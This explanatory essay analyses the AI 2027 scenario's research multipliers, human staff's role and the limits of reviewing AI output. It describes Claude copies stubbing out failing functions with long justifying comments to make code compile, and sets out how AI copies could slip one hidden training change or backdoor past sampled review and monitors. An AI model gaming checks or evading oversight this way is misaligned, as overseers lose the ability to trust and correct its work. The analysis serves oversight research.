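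Whether a multiplier of 50 is possible could depend on whether labour and chips are substitutes or complements. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. In the standard formula, with both inputs weighted equally and a fixed supply of chips, unlimited labour would only double output at an elasticity of 0.5 and would raise it 16-fold at 0.8. A 50-fold rise would need an elasticity of about 0.85, and at 1 or above output has no ceiling.

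The four companies' history doesn't settle which model is right. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, trace the disagreement to whether experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. If experiments do have to grow, the limited data suggest that better software alone couldn't produce runaway progress. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in a huge model, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, and more research might improve their methods for doing so.

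*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents an economic model of when AI labour can replace human labour in research. The model doesn't help with this question because it explicitly leaves out limits on computing power for experiments and training.

The multiplier could still be high even if labour and chips are complements, provided that research taste can keep improving. Unlike extra workers, better taste makes each experiment more valuable, which raises the limit on the speed of research. Kokotajlo and Lifland see no sign that human researchers are close to the limit of taste, and they point to the large differences between researchers in their survey and the enormous salaries that AI companies pay the best ones. This is decent evidence that taste matters among people, but little evidence of how far beyond human level it can go. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge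 this, comparing themselves to a caveman who has waded into the sea and wonders how deep it gets miles from shore.

### How quickly the returns diminish

Even a company with a high multiplier could soon run out of discoveries it can make with its chips. Forecasters describe this with r, the returns to research effort, which is the number of times AI's research ability doubles when the total amount of research doubles. If computing power stays fixed, then once AI does all the research, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

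Kokotajlo and Lifland use a median r of about 4. They derive it from their guess that 1.5 times as much research would take an AI from the level of the median researcher to that of the best, making it about five times as productive. Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI progress could accelerate, put r at 2 in 2022 and, by their account, later lowered it to 1.2.

Davidson starts from efficiency, for example how much less computing power a 2025 algorithm needs to match an AI from 2015, and doubles the result to account for abilities that older methods lacked. Kokotajlo and Lifland think doubling isn't enough, because some abilities might be out of reach for older methods no matter how much computing power they use. In their example, the chess champion Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years without playing as well as the best chess programs.

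They are right that efficiency measures can miss such jumps. But their figure is based on an intuitive guess about how long the jump would take, while Davidson's draws on at least some historical data.

Epoch AI researchers Erdil and Barnett are more pessimistic. As Kokotajlo and Lifland describe their view, r is probably near or below 1 after allowing for chips and data. Even if r starts above 1, it would soon drop, and better software alone would improve efficiency less than tenfold.

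A tenfold improvement halves training costs a little over three times. In *AI 2027*'s example, ordinary research halves them once a year, so a multiplier of 50 would use up the whole gain in little more than three weeks. OpenBrain's September pace might then be possible, but it wouldn't last until November. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that they expect r to stay well above 1 even with these limits.

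More recent work falls between the two positions. Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed research, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. OpenBrain's multiplier rises faster than that, from 4 to 50 in six months.

Chan and colleagues also point out that training the largest models can take three months or more. OpenBrain therefore doesn't get a better workforce as soon as it finds a better algorithm. Companies can improve an existing model without starting again, and more efficient methods shorten training, but nobody knows how far either approach can go.

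### What the forecasters changed

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the forecasts behind the scenario. The old timelines model had ignored diminishing returns in the period before the superhuman coder arrived. It assumed that a multiplier of 2 would double the growth of software efficiency indefinitely. Lifland explained the error to AXRP with an extreme example, in which an AI a million times as productive as human researchers still makes very little progress because algorithms are already almost as good as they can be.

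The error mostly affects the predicted arrival date of the superhuman coder. The takeoff forecast avoids it because it separately estimates how long people would need to close each gap, then divides that time by the multiplier.

The old timelines model also had a bug that overstated how much AIs less capable than a superhuman coder affected research, and it left out computing power for experiments. With Lifland's median settings, these corrections and other changes moved the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from reducing AI's effect on research before that milestone, and about one from including experiments. The forecasters have since moved their dates much earlier as new evidence arrived.

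The new takeoff model focuses on research taste. Lifland told AXRP that unlimited coding labour would speed up research perhaps 15-fold in the model, because the company would still have a limited number of chips and would choose experiments no better than before. But taste five times as good gives five times as much useful research from the same chips.

Whether this leads to runaway progress depends on how much a tenfold improvement in software efficiency raises research output through better taste, and how much more accumulated research another tenfold improvement requires. Progress accelerates without more chips if taste improves faster than discoveries become harder.

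In the original forecast, each doubling of the multiplier took about 70% as long as the one before. The AI Futures Project now calculates that in its median case, if only taste improved, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last. Doublings get faster in only 38% of its simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as much as in the original forecast.

The full model also includes better coding and a growing supply of chips. It gives a 38% chance that the step from superhuman coder to superintelligence happens as fast as the original forecast's median. So the scenario's pace remains possible, but is no longer the expected outcome with these settings. Kokotajlo said at the time that he trusted the model less on takeoff speed than on timelines.

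In August 2026, the AI Futures Project began to model training runs explicitly, because a company benefits from a new method only after training a model with it. This made very fast takeoffs less likely. But early results from a test of research taste led Lifland to expect AI's taste to improve somewhat faster. Halstead, who joined the forecast that month, also allowed for unforeseen delays by setting a minimum of six months for the step from automated coder to human-expert level in all areas in about a quarter of his simulations.

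### What people have measured

Nobody has observed a research multiplier anywhere near 50, and even the present speed-up is hard to measure. Researchers often measure the speed-up in coding, which is only part of AI research. Doubling the speed of coding would less than double the speed of algorithmic progress, and would speed up AI progress as a whole even less.

A METR study cited by the AI Futures Project found that AI made developers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast. METR thought the figures were probably too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. The problem has since become worse, and AXRP host Daniel Filan said METR can't really measure the speed-up any more because no one wants to give up AI.

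Anthropic's employees report much bigger gains. In surveys cited by the AI Futures Project, 30 of the heaviest users of the company's coding tool reported a median speed-up of 1.25x in September 2025, and the geometric mean of employees' estimates in April 2026 was 4x. Kokotajlo thinks employees probably overestimate the speed-up, and the two surveys covered different groups, so part of the rise may not be real. His own estimate for coding in August was 2x, and Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7x for AI research labour as a whole.

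Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and had three AI models estimate how long each change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of work by these estimates on 8% of the days they contributed, up from 2% a year earlier.

That is more than anyone could do by hand in a day, but it is only an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something simpler. But on about three-quarters of their working days, they produced less than 12 hours' worth of work. For a typical change, the highest of the three AI estimates was 2.5 times the lowest.

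The forecasters converted METR's November report from inside Anthropic into a speed-up of 1.7 for AI progress as a whole, which is harder to reconcile with these figures. If coding was only about twice as fast in August, the effect on all AI progress should have been well below 1.7. Either AI's contribution grew quickly in the autumn, AI helps with much more than coding, or at least one of the estimates is wrong.

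Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether today's speed-up is large enough to sustain itself. They use elasticities, which give the percentage change in one thing when another changes by 1%. More efficient algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps find further improvements. Multiplying the elasticities of those two steps gives the strength of the loop. They then add the direct effect of existing progress on new discoveries, which is usually weak because discoveries get harder. If the total is above 1, progress accelerates without additional people or chips.

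They estimate that this would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, to raise AI research productivity by at least 15%. Engineers' reported gains suggest that the increase has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. The index has recently risen by about 15 points a year. At that rate, 9% per point would multiply research productivity by 3.6 in a year, while 15% would multiply it by 8.

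If engineers overestimate their gains, the true return is below 9%. But Cunningham and colleagues find that the return has been rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

Much of the missing evidence is inside the companies. Cunningham and colleagues most want to know how fast algorithms are improving there, how spending is divided among staff, data, experiments and running AI researchers, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. OpenBrain would have all of this in its records, so its managers could track the multiplier as it rose without relying on a survey of eight friends.

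## What the human staff still contribute

OpenBrain's research multiplier measures what the human staff and AI copies achieve together, so it doesn't show how much of the progress depends on the staff. In the scenario, the staff's contribution shrinks between January and September 2027 as the models learn more research skills.

### From managers to a board of directors

In January 2027, Agent-2 takes over most of the work of building and running experiments, but about three-quarters of OpenBrain's scientists still have better research taste than it does. They leave the labour to teams of Agent-2 copies and spend their time dividing up projects, explaining tasks and checking results. *AI 2027* predicts that other employers will value these skills too. By late 2026 in the scenario, people who can manage teams of AIs and check their work earn a great deal, while the job market for junior programmers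 is in turmoil.

By March, Agent-3 has taken over the coding, and OpenBrain keeps its engineers for skills such as research taste, which is harder to train because feedback is slow and examples are scarce. A model can practise on huge numbers of coding problems because a program can be tested within minutes. Finding out whether a line of research was worth pursuing may take months, and even a large company makes few such choices. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that AI knows the research literature and can produce ideas quickly and cheaply, but they think its weaknesses outweigh these advantages at this stage. The engineers' position is still insecure, because OpenBrain immediately uses Agent-3's coding ability to build exercises that will teach the model taste.

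By June, most of the staff can't usefully contribute. Some don't realise this and micromanage their AI teams. Overruling a good decision does obvious damage, but even just requiring approval for each step slows the work considerably. At Agent-3's March speed, a copy loses 30 hours of human-speed thinking for every hour it waits for an answer.

*AI 2027* counts micromanagement as harmful because it hinders research. Someone responsible for oversight might value a manager who stops the work and asks for reasons, even if this doesn't help the research. Staff will learn not to interrupt the work if OpenBrain treats every interruption as a mistake.

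The best researchers still add value through their taste and planning, but many of their ideas are useless because the researchers know less than the AIs. The AIs often reply at once with a report showing that they tested the idea thoroughly three weeks earlier and found it unpromising. Because algorithmic progress is running at ten times the normal pace, a suggestion that arrives three weeks late is behind by about seven months of normal progress.

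These researchers work longer and longer hours and take shifts around the clock. Going from eight hours a day to 16 doubles a person's working time, and never sleeping would only triple it, while the research multiplier rises fivefold between June and September. Shifts ensure that somebody is always awake, but each person still has to catch up on what happened during everyone else's shift. Extra hours also do little to close the knowledge gap, which grows while the researchers are reading.

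In September, a single copy of Agent-4 is a better researcher than anyone on the staff. *AI 2027* compares the staff's role to that of OpenBrain's board of directors. A board approves major decisions and can replace the chief executive, but it doesn't do the company's work and learns about it mostly from the executives it supervises. Similarly, the staff can still shut Agent-4 down, but they depend on AI systems for most of what they know about it.

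Comparing the human staff to a company's directors overstates how well the staff can oversee the research. Directors can usually follow an executive's explanation, and their company doesn't complete a year of research between weekly meetings.

### What the 50% figure implies

AI 2027 makes two claims about June that seem to conflict: most of OpenBrain's human staff can't usefully contribute, but research would slow by 50% if the company removed its whole staff.

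Removing the human staff would cut June's multiplier from 10 to 5. Agent-3 alone would still make as much progress each week as the company made in five weeks before it used AI, and the staff account for the other five weeks' worth. By this measure, OpenBrain's people add five times as much progress per week as when they did all the research themselves. Without them, overall AI progress, which also depends on computing power, would fall by 45%, from about 5.5 times the normal pace to 3.

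Both claims can be true if nearly all the value comes from a few people. OpenBrain's main constraint is chips for experiments, so anyone who steers Agent-3 towards better experiments gets more out of the whole supply. If half the experiments Agent-3 would choose by itself would teach it nothing, a handful of excellent researchers who could replace those with useful ones would double the pace of research without writing any code.

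Those researchers must add more than the 50% figure, because it covers the whole staff, including the managers who do harm. OpenBrain could speed up its research by sending those managers home.

*AI 2027* gives no calculation for the 50%, but its multipliers allow a rough check. In March, Agent-3 and OpenBrain's staff together reach a multiplier of 4. In June, Agent-3 would reach 5 without the staff. The number of copies grows by only a quarter in between, so most of the improvement would have to come from the copies becoming better researchers. Three months seems very short for that, because the model's main weakness is a skill that is hard to train.

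Even if the 50% figure is right, it is little evidence that the human staff control the research. A researcher who suggests a better experiment influences that experiment, but she may not know what the AI copies did with the result or what else they ran that day. People can also control work they don't contribute to, as when a safety inspector closes a factory.

Contributing to the research indirectly helps people keep control. Those who choose experiments know their purpose, so they are more likely to notice a strange result. They also have some leverage, because a company that would lose half its research speed without them has a reason to keep them informed and listen to their objections.

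Most of the staff already had little of this leverage in May, when research was so automated that losing people over security clearances did only moderate harm. By September, even the best researchers have lost most of theirs. *AI 2027* doesn't estimate how much research would slow without people then, but the slowdown would presumably be small if each copy of Agent-4 is better than any of them.

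Alignment research is an exception. In a footnote about the autumn, Kokotajlo and Lifland write that many Agent-3 copies help the silo's alignment researchers. The copies can code experiments rapidly, but the researchers can't trust them to tell a good solution from one that only looks good, so the work has to wait for human judgement. OpenBrain therefore still needs human researchers for the problem that matters most to oversight, but it has only about ten in the silo.

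### How much of the work AI does at real companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a set of figures including an R&D Automation Index. The index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI. Mint describes the scale as running from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without any person involved. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

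Anthropic had already published a different measure, the share of its code that Claude writes, in *When AI builds itself*. OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported how often people still had to help OpenAI's agents with longer tasks. All these figures come from the companies themselves and measure different things.

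| Measure | What the company counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: AI leads | AI research and development work at AL4 | 26% in August 2026, under 1% in February |
| Anthropic: AI collaborates or leads | The same work at AL3 or above | Over 90% in August 2026 |
| Anthropic: code by Claude | Code merged into the company's codebase that Claude wrote | Over 80% in May 2026, low single digits before February 2025 |
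| OpenAI: automated research intern | A system that does well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction | Reached in September 2026 |
| OpenAI: help with longer tasks | Successful agent tasks of four to eight hours in which a person intervened | Over half |

By these definitions, the staff at both companies have roughly the same role as OpenBrain's staff in January 2027, or somewhat earlier. Supervising AL4 work is similar to managing an AI team. Most of Anthropic's work is still at AL3, and OpenAI's people still set its research priorities.

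Anthropic estimated its index from Slack messages and other internal records and used its own models to make the ratings. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method. Another company could apply the same scale and get a different number for similar work.

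Any measure of AI's share of the work can also mislead because, as a reader commented on Redwood Research's blog, AI changes what work a company does. If a team that completes 100 tasks a month gets an AI that leads 35 extra tasks nobody would have had time for, the AI now leads 26% of the team's work, although people do as much as before.

In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Anthropic gives this as an example of work that wouldn't have happened without AI.

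The share of code written by AI is even less informative about people's role, because it doesn't show who decided what the code should do. Some of the code may also matter very little. A post on Redwood Research's blog argued that even if AI wrote 90% of a company's code, its engineers would probably be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to generate lots of code with very little value.

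A project Anthropic published in April 2026 bears more directly on the scenario's question of which research skills people still have to supply. Claude agents studied the open safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. They proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring rules. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

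This looks much like the division of labour at OpenBrain in March, though only on one carefully chosen problem. Progress on that problem was easy to score, and research taste matters most when progress is hard to score.

Anthropic has also tried to test judgement more directly. It collected 129 moments when its researchers had taken a detour while working with Claude, showed various models the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared the answers with what the researcher had done. Anthropic's best model in November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and its best in April 2026 won 64%. The increase suggests that Claude's taste is improving, but the results don't show that it is better than the staff's, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher could have done better.

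People still seemed to be supplying the most important ideas that autumn. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded in its November report that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

### Supervising work that people no longer do

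People who stop doing a job may become worse at supervising it. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025). More than half thought they could fully delegate at most 20% of their work to Claude, so supervision was already a large part of the job. Some worried that their technical skills would weaken because they used them less. Anthropic called this the paradox of supervision, because people need the same skills to catch Claude's mistakes.

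In a study of people using its coding tool, Anthropic found that the more understanding a worker brought to a task, the more good work the agent could do. The study covered users in general rather than the company's own researchers, and it didn't show that using the tool erodes users' understanding. But it suggests that if staff lost their expertise, the AI would do less good work, even while it does all the coding.

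By 2026, one employee quoted in *When AI builds itself* hadn't written any code for about five months. Another felt useless when everything worked, but when everything broke, realised "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". A third missed the small favours colleagues used to ask of each other, which had kept them aware of one another's work. These are a few people's impressions, and they don't measure how much skill anyone has lost. A test of individual skill also wouldn't detect the third employee's loss, because people learn what is happening in a company partly by helping each other.

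The same article reports that Anthropic's staff have been correcting, redirecting or taking over from Claude less and less often for a year, even on the most complex tasks. The company treats this as evidence that Claude's code works. A better model would explain the decline, but so would staff paying less attention or becoming less able to spot mistakes. To tell which explanation is right, Anthropic would need to compare the correction rate with the number of errors staff missed.

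Even people who keep all their skills may not have time to use them. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, mentions informal reports from Anthropic staff that internal models speed up their work about 12-fold. She compares a tenfold gain to a bubble in which a researcher experiences ten days for every day that passes outside. The comparison fits researchers' output, but they still read at their old speed, so they have one day to understand ten days' worth of work.

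### Whether supervision will become the main human job

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect people to keep a much larger role than they have in the scenario. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI. They compare this with industrialisation, when machines took over much manual labour and many workers moved to operating and monitoring the machines. Besides approving individual actions, control includes auditing AI systems, limiting what they can access and building in ways to stop them. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to spend more time specifying what AI should do.

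"AI as Normal Technology" argues that companies will have a commercial reason to supervise AI, because poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be worth using. It adds that regulation can strengthen this incentive, and cites self-driving cars, where Waymo's more careful approach proved more successful than those of Uber and Cruise.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will leave people as far behind as Agent-4 does. Human ability has always depended on tools, so they think the right comparison is between AI and people with good tools. They predict, for example, that AI won't be meaningfully better at forecasting elections than teams of trained people.

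Scott Alexander replied for the AI Futures Project in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). He argued that AI could progress much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect and go well beyond human ability, and that control measures won't be enough if the AI systems have the wrong goals.

The scenario also suggests an answer to the commercial argument. When a self-driving car crashes, the public can see it, and regulators can take its operator off the road. OpenBrain uses Agent-3's research internally, where outsiders can't see the mistakes, and the company may not notice them either because the results look good. It has a commercial reason to keep people who make research faster, but that reason disappears when Agent-4 outperforms them. Meanwhile, competition with DeepCent gives OpenBrain a stronger reason to avoid any supervision that slows the work.

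Narayanan, Kapoor and several AI 2027 authors later narrowed their disagreement in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one. They also agreed that AI would not be a normal technology if systems capable of all human cognitive work arrived and came into use in the near future. They still disagree mainly about whether such systems will arrive soon.

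Anthropic's figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction so far, since people direct or supervise the AI in all the work the company measured. But the pair's prediction about jobs also comes true at OpenBrain, where researchers in June spend most of their time trying to keep up with what the AIs produce. People can spend all their working hours on supervision while the share of AI work they examine falls towards zero. Human control can last only if those hours are enough for the amount and difficulty of the work. Anthropic's index can't show whether they are, because its definition of AL4 requires a person to supervise the task but doesn't specify how closely.

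## Reading the output: how much people can review

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's staff wouldn't have time to read all the research they need to supervise closely, even if they understood every word and recognised every fault they saw. By April 2027, people need several days to double-check what Agent-3 does in one. The safety team can monitor only a small minority of Agent-3's outputs, so Agent-2 and other weaker models monitor the rest. In June, the researchers wake up every morning to another week's worth of progress.

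The scenario doesn't specify whether the "several days" apply to one copy of Agent-3 or to all 200,000, but the figure is plausible only for one. At 30 times human speed, a copy does 90 eight-hour working days of thinking in 24 hours, so checking its work in several days would already be much faster than redoing it. If each copy's daily work took one person three days to check, OpenBrain would need 600,000 full-time checkers, and it has 200 people in the silo.

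A week of progress every night is a little too fast for June, when the multiplier is 10. At that rate, eight hours bring just over three days of progress, and a week's worth takes about 17 hours. The description fits August better, when the multiplier is 25.

Keeping up with progress takes much less reading than checking the work. A researcher could learn from a short report which methods succeeded overnight, but would have to examine the work itself to look for sabotage or a hidden mistake.

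### How much there is to read

The figures in *AI 2027* allow a rough estimate of how much text its AI workforce produces. In September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 each think at about 500 words a second, which comes to 13 trillion words a day. A person who reads 250 words a minute for ten hours a day can read 150,000 words a day. If all 200 OpenBrain employees in the silo read full time at this rate, they would cover 30 million words a day, or about one word in 430,000.

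Most of those employees do other work. If only the 35 who work on security, monitoring, control or alignment read the output, they would see about one word in every 2.5 million.

Most of this output is intermediate reasoning, and some of it is in unreadable neuralese. Reviewers could skip the reasoning and read only finished code and reports. A real project suggests how much less they would have to read. In May 2026, copies of Claude translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from one programming language into another. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the copies wrote 690 million tokens to produce a change of about a million lines. Assuming ten words a line, the finished code was about 2% of everything they wrote.

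The table applies that 2% to OpenBrain, then applies two stricter limits on what people read. The copies run day and night at 50 times human speed, so each day they do the equivalent of 45 million eight-hour working days. The second-to-last row assumes one 500-word report for each of those working days, and the last row assumes one for every thousand working days.

| What people read | Words a day | Share that 200 people can read |
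|---|---|---|
| Everything the copies produce | 13 trillion | 1 in 430,000 |
| Finished work, at 2% of the total | 260 billion | 1 in 8,600 |
| One report per working day | 22.5 billion | 1 in 750 |
| One report per 1,000 working days | 22.5 million | all of it |

People can therefore read everything they receive if the AIs condense it enough. But each report in the last row summarizes about four years of one person's work in 500 words, and Agent-4 would decide what to leave out.

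In a footnote to the race ending, Kokotajlo and Lifland write that people can still read all of the code but can't understand it. "Can read" must mean that people have access to all of it, because at Bun's ratio, OpenBrain's copies could write about 25 billion lines a day in September, and 200 people could read about 3 million.

### Choosing what to read

Since reviewers can read so little, the way they choose it matters a great deal. The simplest method is to pick items at random. If reviewers read a share *s* of all items, and a fault occurs in *k* of them, the chance that they see the fault at least once is:

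1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*

Suppose reviewers read one item in 1,000. If a fault occurs 10,000 times, such as a mistake that AI copies keep making when they design experiments, the chance of seeing it at least once is 99.995%. With 3,000 occurrences, the chance is still 95%. But if one copy makes a single hidden change to Agent-5's training, the chance is 0.1%.

When people review a random sample, their chance of catching a single act equals the share of items they read, so they would have to read half of everything to have an even chance. Random sampling is a good way to learn what the copies usually do, but it can easily miss something that one of them does only once.

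Very small samples miss common faults too. If people read only one item in 430,000, they have about a 2% chance of seeing a fault that occurs 10,000 times. The formula also assumes that the copies can't predict which items people will read. A copy that could predict this would misbehave in the others.

Reviewers can improve their chances by ranking items by risk and reading the riskiest first. Changes to a model's training or to the company's security would rank high and routine tests low. The chance of catching a single harmful act is the chance that the ranking puts it on the reading list, multiplied by the share of the list that people read. Suppose the list contains one report in 1,000 and has a 90% chance of including the harmful one. With 45 million reports a day, the list would have 45,000 entries, which 200 people could just about read. They would have a 90% chance of seeing the harmful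 report, compared with 0.1% if they read a random sample of the same size.

That 90% is hard to achieve, because ranking the reports requires anticipating what a harmful act looks like. It also requires looking at all 45 million reports, which only AI systems could do. Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate that if OpenBrain uses 1% of its computing power on a monitor that needs a tenth as much computing power as Agent-4, it can check a tenth of Agent-4's processing. But their calculation assumes that Agent-4 uses all of the company's chips. The copies that do research use only about 6%, so the same 1% would be enough to check everything they do.

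Automated tests also cover every item, and they catch a fault that occurs once as easily as one that occurs thousands of times, but they only check what somebody thought to test. A program can pass all its tests and still contain a backdoor that none of them covers.

Reviewers also often judge work by its appearance, which AI makes a much less useful guide to quality. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) argues that academic reviewers used to treat long, polished papers as evidence of careful work, which was reasonable when writing well took effort. Now one author can generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a conference subcommittee can read in a review cycle, so Kostakos proposes that reviewers mostly ignore the writing. At OpenBrain, polish would be an even worse guide because Agent-3 tends to produce work that looks good.

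### What happened when a company tripled its code

Real companies already have a milder version of this problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that set out in June 2025 to use AI to double its engineers' output, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which colleagues can review before it becomes part of the program. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

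By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written. It had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
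| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests also grew. The number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The number that received a written comment from a person rose by about two-thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers did.

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. If reviewers had simply become more efficient, they would probably have written more comments too, although some of the silent approvals may have followed a careful reading.

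The company didn't solve the problem by reviewing faster. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a commented human review took at least 63 hours from start to finish. This threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. For all merged pull requests, the same threshold fell in early 2026, but only because more of them bypassed this kind of review.

He and colleagues consider the company an unusually favourable setting for AI, because it paid for coding tools without limits and had many new projects. Its results may not be typical, but a threefold increase in output there was enough to nearly halve the share of work that received a written comment from a person.

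*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compares how people review AI-generated and human-written pull requests in the same open-source projects. According to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), which summarises its results, many of the AI-generated pull requests received no review. When people did get involved, they often steered the AI agent instead of checking its code independently.

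The evidence is mixed on how much extra work each AI-written change causes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* also describes a study of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. He et al. found no increase in rounds, but AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. They compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, which could partly explain why the two studies' findings differ. These effects are small compared with the growth in volume.

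*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that these studies cover review activity, outcomes and project policies but offer limited insight into how individual reviewers judge AI-written changes. They therefore show little about how carefully anyone reads those changes.

### What steady merge and revert rates show

The company's code didn't obviously get worse as people reviewed less of it. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although in their figures the share of pull requests that failed to merge rose from 9% to 15%. The merge rate is a poor measure of quality because it depends on the reviewers, and it would be high if they approved everything without reading it.

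Reverts, which undo earlier changes, are better evidence because they usually happen after a change has caused trouble. Their share of pull requests fell slightly, but only because other pull requests grew faster. The number of reverts per developer rose about 1.4-fold.

Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for pull requests as a whole. The researchers couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced. They also checked whether developers were especially likely to fix bugs soon after merging AI-written code. Fixes were about five percentage points more common in the week after a merge, but so were new features, which suggests that these developers were just busier.

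The steady revert rate is decent evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which is all He and colleagues claim. It doesn't show that review still works. The AI reviewers may be catching the faults that people used to catch, but the rate would also have stayed steady if people had never caught many faults, or if the new faults take longer to cause visible problems than the study lasted.

The bigger problem for oversight is that people can only revert faults they notice. Users will complain if a change breaks the program, but a backdoor that breaks nothing could stay in the code for years without affecting the revert rate. A company could test its reviewers more directly by planting known faults and counting how many they find.

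Engineers also learn what is in their company's code by reviewing it. If none of them reads a change, they may not know what it does, even if it works correctly.

### How one engineer reviewed a million lines

The Bun project shows how much a person can do without reading most of the code. Bun's creator, Sumner, works at Anthropic, which owns the project. He used a pre-release version of Claude to convert 535,496 lines from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

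About 64 copies of Claude worked at once, together writing up to 1,300 lines a minute. A person who reads 250 words a minute can read about 25 ten-word lines in that time. At that speed, reading the finished change once would have taken Sumner about 67 ten-hour days.

Sumner spent much of his effort on the process that produced the code. Before the main work began, he talked with Claude for about three hours about how to translate common patterns, turned the results into a written guide, and tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. During the port, two other copies of Claude reviewed every change, instructed to look for reasons it was wrong. Sumner read a lot of the new code next to the old and checked that the AI reviewers were catching the differences.

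When Sumner noticed a recurring fault, he changed the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. When he asked the copies to get the code to compile, they started replacing functions that had errors with empty stand-ins and writing suspiciously long comments to justify their workarounds. He told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours. He didn't need to read much to find this fault, because it occurred in so many places.

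Sumner relied heavily on Bun's existing tests to catch faults that occurred only once. The tests make more than a million individual checks and work whichever language Bun is written in. He merged the new version after it had passed every test on six platforms and he had made sure the tests were really running.

The port still introduced 19 known regressions, meaning things that had worked before and no longer did. One came from a placeholder number that Claude had left in the code. It cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, too few for some real projects. Neither the AI reviewers nor the tests had stopped it.

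The team has fixed all 19 regressions found so far, which is a small number for a change of this size, though there may be others. Sumner also reports that Anthropic's coding tool has run on the new version since June and that hardly anyone noticed the switch. Willison (2026) examined his own copy of the tool in July and found convincing signs that it was running on the new version.

A translation is unusually easy to check, because the old program shows what the new one should do. Sumner says that anyone who understands the original code can understand the translated code. OpenBrain's researchers checking a new training method would have no old version to compare it with. They would also have far less time, because at Bun's ratio of total text to finished code, the September workforce could produce a change of this size about every three and a half seconds.

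## Judging research by systems better at it than the judges

Even if OpenBrain's researchers had unlimited time to read what the AI copies write, they would still have to judge whether the research is good, and by September 2027 every copy is a better researcher than they are.

To evaluate a piece of research, someone has to check whether the code runs the intended experiment, the data are real and the comparison is fair. They also have to interpret the results, because even a well-run experiment can fail to support the researchers' conclusion. And they have to judge whether the question was worth the time and computing power, because a well-run experiment can still produce nothing useful.

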